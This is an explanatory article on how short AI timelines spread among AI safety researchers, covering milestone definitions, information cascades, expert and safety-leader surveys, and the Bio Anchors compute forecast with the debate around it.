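# How Short AI Timelines Spread Among AI Safety Researchers

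## What short timelines are and how a belief about them can spread

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or impact. Someone with short timelines expects AI to reach that level within a few years. Many AI safety researchers, who work to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, now have short timelines. This affects which jobs they take, what they study and what their funders pay for. Observers disagree about whether these researchers drew the same conclusion from the same evidence or took it from each other.

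### Time until what

Every timeline needs a milestone, and people who argue about timelines often have different ones in mind. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists half a dozen, including the points when a system with some particular capability exists, when AI has taken over AI research, and when human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. These events could be years apart.

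The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it by its impact, roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is defined by ability and usually means AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do, though authors draw the line in different places. The AI company Anthropic uses "powerful AI" for systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In March 2025 it told the US government to expect such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, as the safety non-profit Redwood Research recorded.

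Other milestones concern the automation of AI research itself, which matters because an AI that can do this research can speed up the development of its successors. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has defined several. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines the Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. It also describes Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which would outdo top human experts at virtually every task.

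Which of two forecasters has shorter timelines can depend on which of these milestones is meant. In the comments under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster reported expecting the Automated Coder somewhat sooner than Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project does, but Top-Expert-Dominating AI somewhat later.

### Median and mode

A careful forecast is a probability distribution over possible arrival dates. In conversation, people reduce it to one number, as in "I have a two-year timeline". *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short note on the forum LessWrong, suggests that most speakers probably mean the median, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. The mean doesn't work because it is infinite or undefined if there is any chance that AGI never arrives. One reader replied that they usually think of the mode, the most likely year, and that this tends to make timelines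 sound shorter.

An invented example shows why. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster holds these views about AGI:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that AGI has arrived by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 16% | 26% |
| 2029 | 12% | 38% |
| 2030 | 8% | 46% |
| 2031 | 6% | 52% |
| 2032 to 2040 | 23% | 75% |
| After 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Never | 10% | |

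Her mode is 2028 and her median is 2031. She can truthfully give either year, but a listener who hears "2028" may not realise that she puts 84% of her probability on other years. AI forecasts tend to have this lopsided shape. The AI Futures Project told a reader that this is partly because computing power and human labour are projected to grow more slowly further into the future, which spreads the later part of the distribution over many years.

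The same gap caused confusion over *AI 2027*, in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. When the group published new forecasts, several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median, and so overstated how much later the forecasts had become. The AI Futures Project tried to correct this mistake in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the distribution instead of one year. The invented forecaster would then report about a one in four chance of AGI by the end of 2028, and three in four by the end of 2040.

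### The safety community and its expectations

The safety community is the small group of researchers, funders, forecasters and forum writers who work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time workers, about 600 of them technical, up from a total of 400 three years earlier. Some work at the companies that build the most advanced models, and others at universities or at non-profits such as Apollo Research and METR, which test those models.

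Much of the money comes from donors close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks causes by how much good a donation can do. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* counts more than $205 million since January 2024 from one such donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also Transformer's main funder. Members of the community argue on LessWrong, its more selective offshoot the AI Alignment Forum, and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum). Many live in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, where colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. The article warns that people who share "the same handful of buildings" may mistake groupthink for truth.

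The community has more than one circle, however. In *aog's Shortform*, the LessWrong user aog describes the research group Epoch as a separate scene with its own thinkers and key ideas, including long timelines. Closeness alone evidently does not produce short timelines.

Timelines in much of the community have nonetheless shortened a great deal. In 2016 Open Philanthropy saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* called even that view very contentious. A forecast Kokotajlo made in 2018 suggests that his median for AGI was then around 2070, and Lifland's was about 2060 in 2021. By January 2026, after several reversals, Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2030 and Lifland's was the start of 2035. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and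 Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz puts the chance a little under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting.

### Four routes to agreement

To explain why so many people moved in the same direction, we need to distinguish between the beliefs they reached by considering the arguments and those they took on trust. MichaelA (2021), in *Independent impressions*, calls the first kind an independent impression, meaning what someone would believe if they gave no weight to the fact that others believe it. An independent impression can draw on other people's reasons, so a researcher persuaded by a colleague's chart still has one. If the researcher accepts the colleague's predicted date because the colleague is clever, that is deference, which means adopting a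 belief because someone else holds it.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether someone was persuaded by an argument or deferred to the person making it. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022) pointed out that listeners may think a technical argument has changed their minds when it only gave them an excuse to defer to the speaker. A forecaster commenting on *Broad Timelines*, an EA Forum essay, tries to give probabilities close to their view before deferring to others, but admits that the two are hard to separate after so many conversations.

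**Shared evidence** can lead people to the same belief independently. If a new model completes a task that everyone thought was five years away, forecasters who have never met may all shorten their timelines that week. Their agreement is then a sign that the evidence was clear.

**Copying one another.** Agreement can also grow when people hear each other's conclusions but not the reasons behind them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains how this happens using three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, and the same model applies to timelines. Suppose that AGI will come either soon or late, and that both are equally likely before anyone sees any evidence. Each person has one private piece of evidence, which points to the truth with probability *p*, somewhat above one half. They then take turns announcing "soon" or "late".

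Ann goes by her own evidence. Bob can work out Ann's evidence from her answer. If his evidence agrees with hers, he repeats her answer, and if it conflicts, the two pieces cancel and he tosses a coin. Suppose both say "soon". Carol knows that Ann's evidence pointed to "soon" and that Bob's probably did too, so she says "soon" even if her own evidence points to "late". Her answer therefore gives the next person no new information, which leaves that person in the same position as Carol. The result is an information cascade, in which everyone from Carol on says "soon" regardless of their own evidence, even though each person has reasoned correctly.

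The probability that the cascade settles on the right answer is *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]. If each piece of evidence is right 70% of the time, the crowd is right about 75% of the time, only five percentage points better than a person alone. If the same people had shared their evidence, their accuracy would have approached 100% as the group grew. Both groups end up unanimous, so an outsider who only counts opinions cannot tell which group is better informed.

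The model depends on announcements being coarse. When people can choose from a continuous range, small differences in private evidence usually lead to small differences in their choices, and Bikhchandani and colleagues report that cascades then generally do not form. Publishing a probability distribution comes close to this case, but just saying that one has short timelines or deciding to change careers does not.

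**Copying the same few sources.** If everyone thinks Ann's evidence is even slightly better than their own, Bob immediately follows her, as do all the others, and the group knows only what Ann knew. In the example above, the group's accuracy falls back to just over 70%. Clarke suspected in 2022 that something similar had happened with timelines, with nearly everything people knew coming from perhaps ten forecasters and listeners treating each repetition as a separate opinion.

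Evan Gaensbauer, commenting on Clarke's post, recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen acquaintances said AI was about to pass a certain threshold. Hardly any of them could explain why, and the ones he questioned further said the claim came from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. About a year later, Hassabis turned out to be right. People can thus reach a true belief by deferring to someone well informed, but a dozen people repeating Hassabis provide no more evidence than he did.

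**Selection.** People may also believe in short timelines before they join the field. Someone who expects AGI within five years has a strong reason to work on AI safety, while someone who expects it in a century will probably do something else. Another comment under Clarke's post compares philosophers of religion, 70% of whom accept or lean towards theism, with philosophers in general, at 16%. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* tried to estimate how large the effect could be, using an older comparison in which AGI researchers expected human-level AI roughly two decades sooner than other AI researchers. It treats that gap as about the most that selection could explain, since wishful thinking or real expertise might account for some of it.

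Critics who suspect copying often call it herding. The word has several meanings in economics. Bikhchandani and colleagues use it for any group whose members act alike from some point on, even if they all saw good evidence and got the answer right. Critics of the safety community mean something narrower, that opinions converged because of imitation or social reward rather than shared evidence.

### Telling the routes apart

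*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) starts from the question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? If Ian and Joey both jump, Ian might have been inspired by Joey. They might have become friends because both like thrills. Or they might both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940, when jumping is sensible.

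Shalizi and Thomas prove that observational data alone cannot, in general, distinguish influence between friends from the effects of an unmeasured trait that led them to become friends. Suppose Joey and Ian are friends, and Joey's timelines shorten one year and Ian's the next. Joey's change is evidence of Joey's temperament, such as a readiness to trust trend lines. Friends tend to have similar temperaments, so it is also evidence of Ian's, which affects what Ian will come to believe. Joey's earlier view therefore predicts Ian's later one even if they never discuss AI.

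Copying among friends can also make a social trait look like the cause of a choice. In a simulation by Shalizi and Thomas, people copied their friends at random, and friends tended to be of the same social type. After a while, choices correlated with type, even though type had no effect on them. If a survey found shorter timelines among engineers than among policy researchers, engineering knowledge would not necessarily be the cause.

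More detailed records can narrow the possibilities. If people are responding to public evidence, those who never speak to each other, including sceptics, should shift soon after it appears and shift back after disappointing results. If people copy one another, the friends of those who changed early should shift before strangers who read the same papers. Reliance on a few sources can be revealed by asking people whom they defer to and tracing the names back, which is why Clarke promoted a survey on deference. Detecting selection requires individual histories, because the community's average timeline can shorten without any member changing their mind if newcomers arrive with short timelines and doubters leave.

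The firmness of a consensus is a less reliable sign of how it formed than it seems. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, people in a cascade know that it rests on little evidence, so one modest piece of public news can break it. Quick revision after news is therefore as consistent with a cascade as with an honest reading of the evidence. Clarke instead fears that people who mistake repetition for confirmation will hold their views too firmly. Penalties for dissent would also make agreement harder to shift.

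One person can also adopt shorter timelines through several routes. In the AI Futures Project's published history, Lifland recalls discounting short timelines in 2021 because he thought people who held them were more likely to go into AI safety. In July 2022 he moved his median from 2060 to 2050, after AI systems did much better than he had predicted on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In mid-2024 he moved his median, by then 2038, to 2035. He doesn't remember exactly why, but thinks it was partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines.

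## What surveys say about how common short timelines are

Surveys cover far more people than Lifland's history, which describes one forecaster. Most have polled AI researchers in general, and only a few have polled safety researchers. The results suggest that leading safety researchers expect very capable AI to arrive more than a decade earlier than most other experts do. Even so, in early 2026 only about a fifth of one group of safety leaders put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50% or more, and the group's median forecast was seven years away.

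### AI researchers in general

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest survey series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which covers people who have published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that 352 people answered in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

The latest answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish them until 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) notes that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

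These researchers were still worried about AI. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, notes that most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. Evidently many people outside the safety community worry about AI, so widespread concern in a survey does not show that short timelines are common.

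AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines human-level AI, which it calls "high-level machine intelligence," as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in jury service, and to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. They were also to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

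Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching this point. The others gave the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 40 years. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts combined the 1,714 answers by fitting a smooth probability curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and averaging the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts says the date had moved by only about a year between 2016 and 2022.

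The combined date may not be one that any respondent would give. Suppose one researcher sees a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and another sees a 10% chance. The average of the two estimates is 50%, so the combined median is 2040, although the first researcher's own median is earlier and the second's is later. AI Impacts acknowledges that fitting and combining the curves both require judgement.

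About 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part. In a comment under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader suspected that researchers who were unconcerned about AI had been less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tested for participation bias in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found that most of the groups they compared responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the sample's makeup, but within each group, people's opinions could still have affected whether they responded. If the reader is right, and unconcerned researchers also expect AI later, the true median for the field is later than 2047.

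### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asked some respondents about a second milestone, "full automation of labor", at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined median for this was 2116, 69 years after the date for every task. In the 2022 survey the gap was 104 years, with 2060 for every task and 2164 for every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a 2016 survey in which the median answer gave full automation a 50% chance of arriving within 100 years.

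This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too, so the two milestones should arrive at about the same time.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats full automation as the later milestone because it requires economic deployment as well as ability. But AI Impacts asked about feasibility in both questions and told respondents not to consider deployment, though they may well have done so anyway. Another possible explanation is that "task" makes people think of something small and separate, such as writing a summary, while "occupation" makes them think of everything a surgeon, for example, deals with in a working day.

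The choice of question matters more than most of the disagreements between groups. The same survey of AI researchers produced dates of 2047 and 2116 for different questions, so a critic can make safety researchers look extreme by citing 2116, and someone else can make them look only mildly impatient by citing 2047.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids part of this problem by asking several groups the same questions at the same time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, describes monthly surveys of the public and of experts who include computer scientists, economists and technologists. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have exceptionally good records of predicting events, mostly in geopolitics.

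Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports survey results from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also be commercially available and cost at most five times as much as the human labour.

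Panelists first estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. Panelists then estimated when this would happen, assuming it did. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement, but their median year was 2047.

These dates sound earlier than they are because they assume that agreement comes before 2100. A forecaster who held exactly the experts' median views would give that an 80% chance. If it does, she would give a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 and a 75% chance that it comes by 2065. Her overall chance of agreement is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, by 2065, so her unconditional median lies between those years. She could expect AGI itself somewhat sooner, because a majority of the panel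 might take a while to recognise it.

The same panelists expected much faster progress on a narrower measure. METR tracks AI's task horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate. The median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

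Experts thus expected two decades to pass between AI that usually completes a day's programming and AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* suggests that one reason forecasters can agree about benchmarks but not about AGI is that they disagree about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI. In its example, this is a large part of the disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades.

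In one LEAP question, panelists considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* objects that there was no option for progress slower than the "slow" scenario. That scenario was already ambitious, according to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, which cites a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robots who expected a general-purpose household humanoid only around 2035. The 23% chance of rapid progress that *Introducing LEAP* attributed to the average expert is hard to interpret because panelists who expected AI to stall had no way to say so.

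### Leaders in AI safety

The most informative recent poll of the safety community took place in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for people who lead work on risks to humanity's survival. The organisers asked attendees by when they thought there was a 50% chance of AGI, meaning AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. As in AI Impacts' survey, the question was about when automation would be feasible, and machines had to be both better and cheaper than people.

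The median of the 59 published answers was 2033, and the middle half ran from 2031 to 2036. About 22% of respondents saw at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and 73% saw at least that chance by 2035. Separately, 48 people gave the year by which they saw a 25% chance, and the median was 2030. Several attendees said they gave later dates because the question included manual work. One would have answered one to three years earlier if it had covered only computer jobs.

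The leaders' answers were much closer together than AI researchers' had been. By one forum commenter's reading of AI Impacts' 2023 chart, the middle half of researchers' medians for full automation ran from around 2045 to some time after 2120. But people who agree closely on a median can still be very uncertain individually. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) were 2027 and 2195.

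The invitation list also helps explain the agreement. A critic in the forum discussion wrote that the organisers had picked people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and guessed that the attendees represented about 30% of thinking on these risks. One organiser accepted that the event selected heavily for such views. Another commenter said a fuller sample would need to include groups such as academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. The poll measured the beliefs of a well-connected part of the safety community, and the typical estimate among the other 1,000 or so people in the field could be earlier or later than 2033.

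### The groups side by side

| Survey | Respondents | Asked | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Summit on Existential Security | Safety leaders | February 2026 | AI can fully automate over 90% of 2025 roles | 2033 |
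| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, assuming they do so before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts | April–May 2026 | AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2028 |
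| Forecasting Research Institute | US public | April–May 2026 | Same | 2037 |

The fairest comparison is between the safety leaders and LEAP's experts, who answered only two or three months apart. Their medians differ by 17 years, and would differ by more without LEAP's condition. The definitions do not obviously explain the gap, because each milestone is harder in one way. The Summit's covers manual jobs, while LEAP's requires AI to match very good professionals in every office occupation. Comparing the safety leaders with AI Impacts' respondents is riskier, because more than two years of rapid progress separate the two surveys.

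Some people outside the safety community also have short timelines. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that the median national security professional's best guess for AGI was 2032, with 90% confidence that it would arrive by 2040. The sample size was 111, according to the title of Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. A best guess may be a mode (the most likely year), and these respondents may have had a different idea of AGI, so the 2032 figure does not show that they expect faster progress than the safety leaders. It does make it harder to argue that only people immersed in the safety community's ideas could predict such a date.

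People who work at an AI company differ even more from the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The 39% is surprisingly high given that the public's median year for eight-hour software tasks in LEAP was 2037. The two results don't strictly conflict, but they suggest that the public's answers depend a good deal on what a question brings to mind.

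### The missing time series

There is no good data on how AI safety researchers' timelines have changed over time. LessWrong's user surveys and surveys of effective altruists include many people who do no safety research, and one-off polls of alignment researchers have used different questions and samples. Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their changing forecasts, but they are two unusually public forecasters in a field of 1,100, so their forecasts can't show how the field's views have changed.

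A better record would track the same people over time, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with LEAP, so that newcomers cannot cause changes in the results. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP's panelists rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, while the public's ratings barely changed.

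Without a similar panel of safety researchers, nobody can measure how much selection contributed to the community's shift. The existing polls are also going out of date quickly. All of those in the table came before METR's November 2026 estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. Mowshowitz describes many people reconsidering their timelines after that estimate.

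## Forecasts built on computing power

In the early 2020s, the AI safety community's best-known attempt to derive a date from stated assumptions was a report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. The report, usually called Bio Anchors, estimates how much computation training transformative AI would take and when a developer could afford it. Its median estimate was 2050, and for several years much of the community compared its own timelines with that date.

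Cotra made Open Philanthropy's comparison with the industrial revolution more precise. She defined transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast, at 20–30% a year instead of 2–3%, if people used it wherever it was profitable.

### The computation needed

Researchers measure training computation in FLOP, a count of individual arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Nobody knew how much computation transformative AI would take, but the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra asked how much computation had gone into producing a brain. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the answer depends on what counts as the brain's training. Cotra used six answers, or anchors.

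The lifetime anchor counts the operations in one person's brain from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor counts those in every nervous system since the first neurons, assuming about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm. The other four start from the brain's processing power and estimate how much data an AI of that power would need. In the genome anchor, the AI has as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes. In the three neural network anchors, it has as many as a present-day neural network of that power would have.

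For these four anchors the calculation is:

Training computation = operations per second of experience × number of training examples × seconds of experience per example

The last term is the horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but might be months for running a company. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty, and the three neural network anchors differ only in the horizon they assume.

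| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All of the above are far too low | | 10% |

Each requirement is the middle of a wide distribution, and the weights are Cotra's own judgement. All of them assume the algorithms of 2020.

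### When a developer could afford it

The second half of the model projects three trends and multiplies them:

Affordable computation = dollars spent on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar × improvement in algorithms since 2020

The third term accounts for better algorithms, which get the same result from fewer operations. Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025. She expected spending to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she expected that amount to double every two and a half years. She expected algorithms to become twice as efficient every two to three years.

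A simplified calculation for 2040 uses a doubling time of two and a half years for both hardware and algorithms. Spending would have doubled seven and a half times since 2025, to about $180 billion. Hardware and algorithms would each have doubled eight times since 2020, a 256-fold gain for each.

(1.8 × 10¹¹ dollars) × (2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar) × 256 ≈ 1.2 × 10³³ FLOP

That is more than the lifetime and short-horizon anchors require, about what the genome anchor requires, and about one twenty-fifth of what the medium-horizon anchor requires. To get the probability for a given year, the model multiplies each anchor's weight by the chance that the anchor is affordable by then, and adds the results.

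The full model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The probability reached 10% in 2031, and the median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model probably overestimated the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, when regulation or a shortage of data might hold developers back, and underestimated it in the distant future, when they would probably have found another way to develop it.

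The anchors span a factor of ten trillion, but errors in the computing requirement shift the forecast date less than that range suggests. In the worked example, affordable computation increases by a factor of about 2.5 each year, so a requirement set a thousand times too high delays the forecast date by only about eight years. An error in the growth rate matters more because it compounds every year.

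### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about AI risk for two decades, thought the method was a mistake. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but they can't graph the knowledge, and they know almost nothing about how much computing power each level requires. The brain doesn't help them estimate that, he argues, because evolution built it by methods quite unlike an engineer's.

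Yudkowsky draws an analogy with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. We can see that this comparison is useless because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more useful only because we know less about how they use it.

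Yudkowsky cited a precedent from 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power, projected when supercomputers would match it and predicted strong AI for around 2010. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, almost on schedule, but strong AI didn't follow. Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a joke that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away, and Cotra's 2020 report, which put it in 2050, fit the pattern.

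Yudkowsky did think he could predict the direction of the error, and that Cotra's date was too late. Knowledge accumulates, he argued, so by 2050 researchers would probably have found a method that needed less computing power than the one she had assumed.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, accepted many criticisms of the report but thought they missed its purpose. Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* treats the model as an estimate of when developers could afford one very expensive route to transformative AI. By then they will probably have taken that route or found a cheaper one, so the estimate is a soft upper limit on the date. A cheaper method would therefore be a reason to expect AI earlier, as Yudkowsky did, but not to discard the calculation.

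Karnofsky also defended Moravec. If transformative AI came around 2060, as Karnofsky then expected, Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 would have been much closer than the common assumption that no such AI was foreseeable.

The upper limit holds only if the expensive approach works at all, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that the design behind GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Cotra herself used 2050 as a rough central estimate, after weighing the reasons for an earlier date against a general caution about dramatic claims, whereas Karnofsky treated 2050 as a late limit. People could therefore arrive at quite different timelines depending on whose reading they followed.

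### Shorter dates from the same framework

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. She raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from about 15% to 35%, and gave 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

Her most important reason for the ten-year shift was that she was now forecasting a less capable AI. In 2020 she had pictured one that could do almost anything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought AI that could automate most of AI research would be enough, because it could quickly develop the remaining abilities. If scientist-level AI needed ten more years of human work, AI that sped up the field tenfold would produce it in one. Programming also gives quick feedback, which made the shorter horizons more plausible.

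Cotra also had reason to shorten her timelines because larger models had kept improving and progress on some benchmarks had beaten forecasters' expectations. In addition, a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated, a difference equal to about two and a half years of growth at the rates above. However, a model of a given size needed more training data than she had assumed, which was a reason for longer timelines.

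Cotra also described social pressure to shorten her timelines. Most of her friends and colleagues had short timelines, and for two years she had constantly heard that hers were too long and almost never that they were too short. She also saw a reason not to revise them much, since a large change would make her earlier view look less reasonable. Her account is good evidence that the social pressure existed, but she couldn't say how far it had moved her estimate.

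Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, then added AI's contribution to AI research to the model. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that automating all of them would take 10,000 times as much effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) as automating 20%. In the model, hardware and algorithms improve faster as AI takes over more research tasks, so AI can automate the next tasks sooner. With his best-guess inputs, the transition took about 12 years without this feedback and about five with it. When he varied the inputs to reflect his uncertainty, the median was about three years.

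Davidson used the same estimates of the computation needed for AGI as Bio Anchors, but his median year was 2043 rather than 2053. The feedback explains only part of the difference, because he also allowed for higher spending and for running AI systems on enormous amounts of computation.

### From a draft to a common number

Cotra's colleagues saw the report before the public did. David Roodman reviewed it in April 2020, according to an EA Forum note, *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. When the report appeared on LessWrong that September, Cotra (2020) warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were still in flux and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She asked readers not to share it in a "low-bandwidth way", such as posting a key graph on Twitter.

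Cotra's draft ran to more than 200 pages, and people wrote shorter versions. Karnofsky wrote one for general readers, *Forecasting Transformative AI* on Cold Takes, and said he found Cotra's forecast the most informative. Alexander covered the dispute with Yudkowsky in *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten, and told readers that Open Philanthropy probably had most of the money in the field. In 2022 Epoch AI thought that few people had read the full report but that it had probably influenced many safety researchers in a major way. A survey also found that many people deferred to Cotra on timelines.

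People repeating the forecast could easily leave out the spread of its distribution. The headline of Stein-Perlman (2022), *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, gave the new median. A commenter suggested adding the 15% chance by 2030, so that readers wouldn't think they were safe until 2040.

People who relied on the report did not all adopt its median. Karnofsky's median was about 2060, and he knew several people who had used the same analysis to arrive at 15 years or less. The LessWrong essay *The Bio Anchors Forecast* treats the report as support for "short-ish" timelines. Readers could replace the assumptions they disliked because the report set them out.

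People disagree about how much Cotra's forecast influenced grants. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him that her view was typical of the views that would decide whether his research institute got funding. He believes that such long timelines determined where the money went, at the expense of sounder views. One person replied that most of the funder's AI safety money went to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk, because many staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios. Both accounts could be true, since a funder can expect AI in 2050 and still spend mainly on the chance that it comes sooner. But both are recollections, and a study of the grants themselves would be better evidence.

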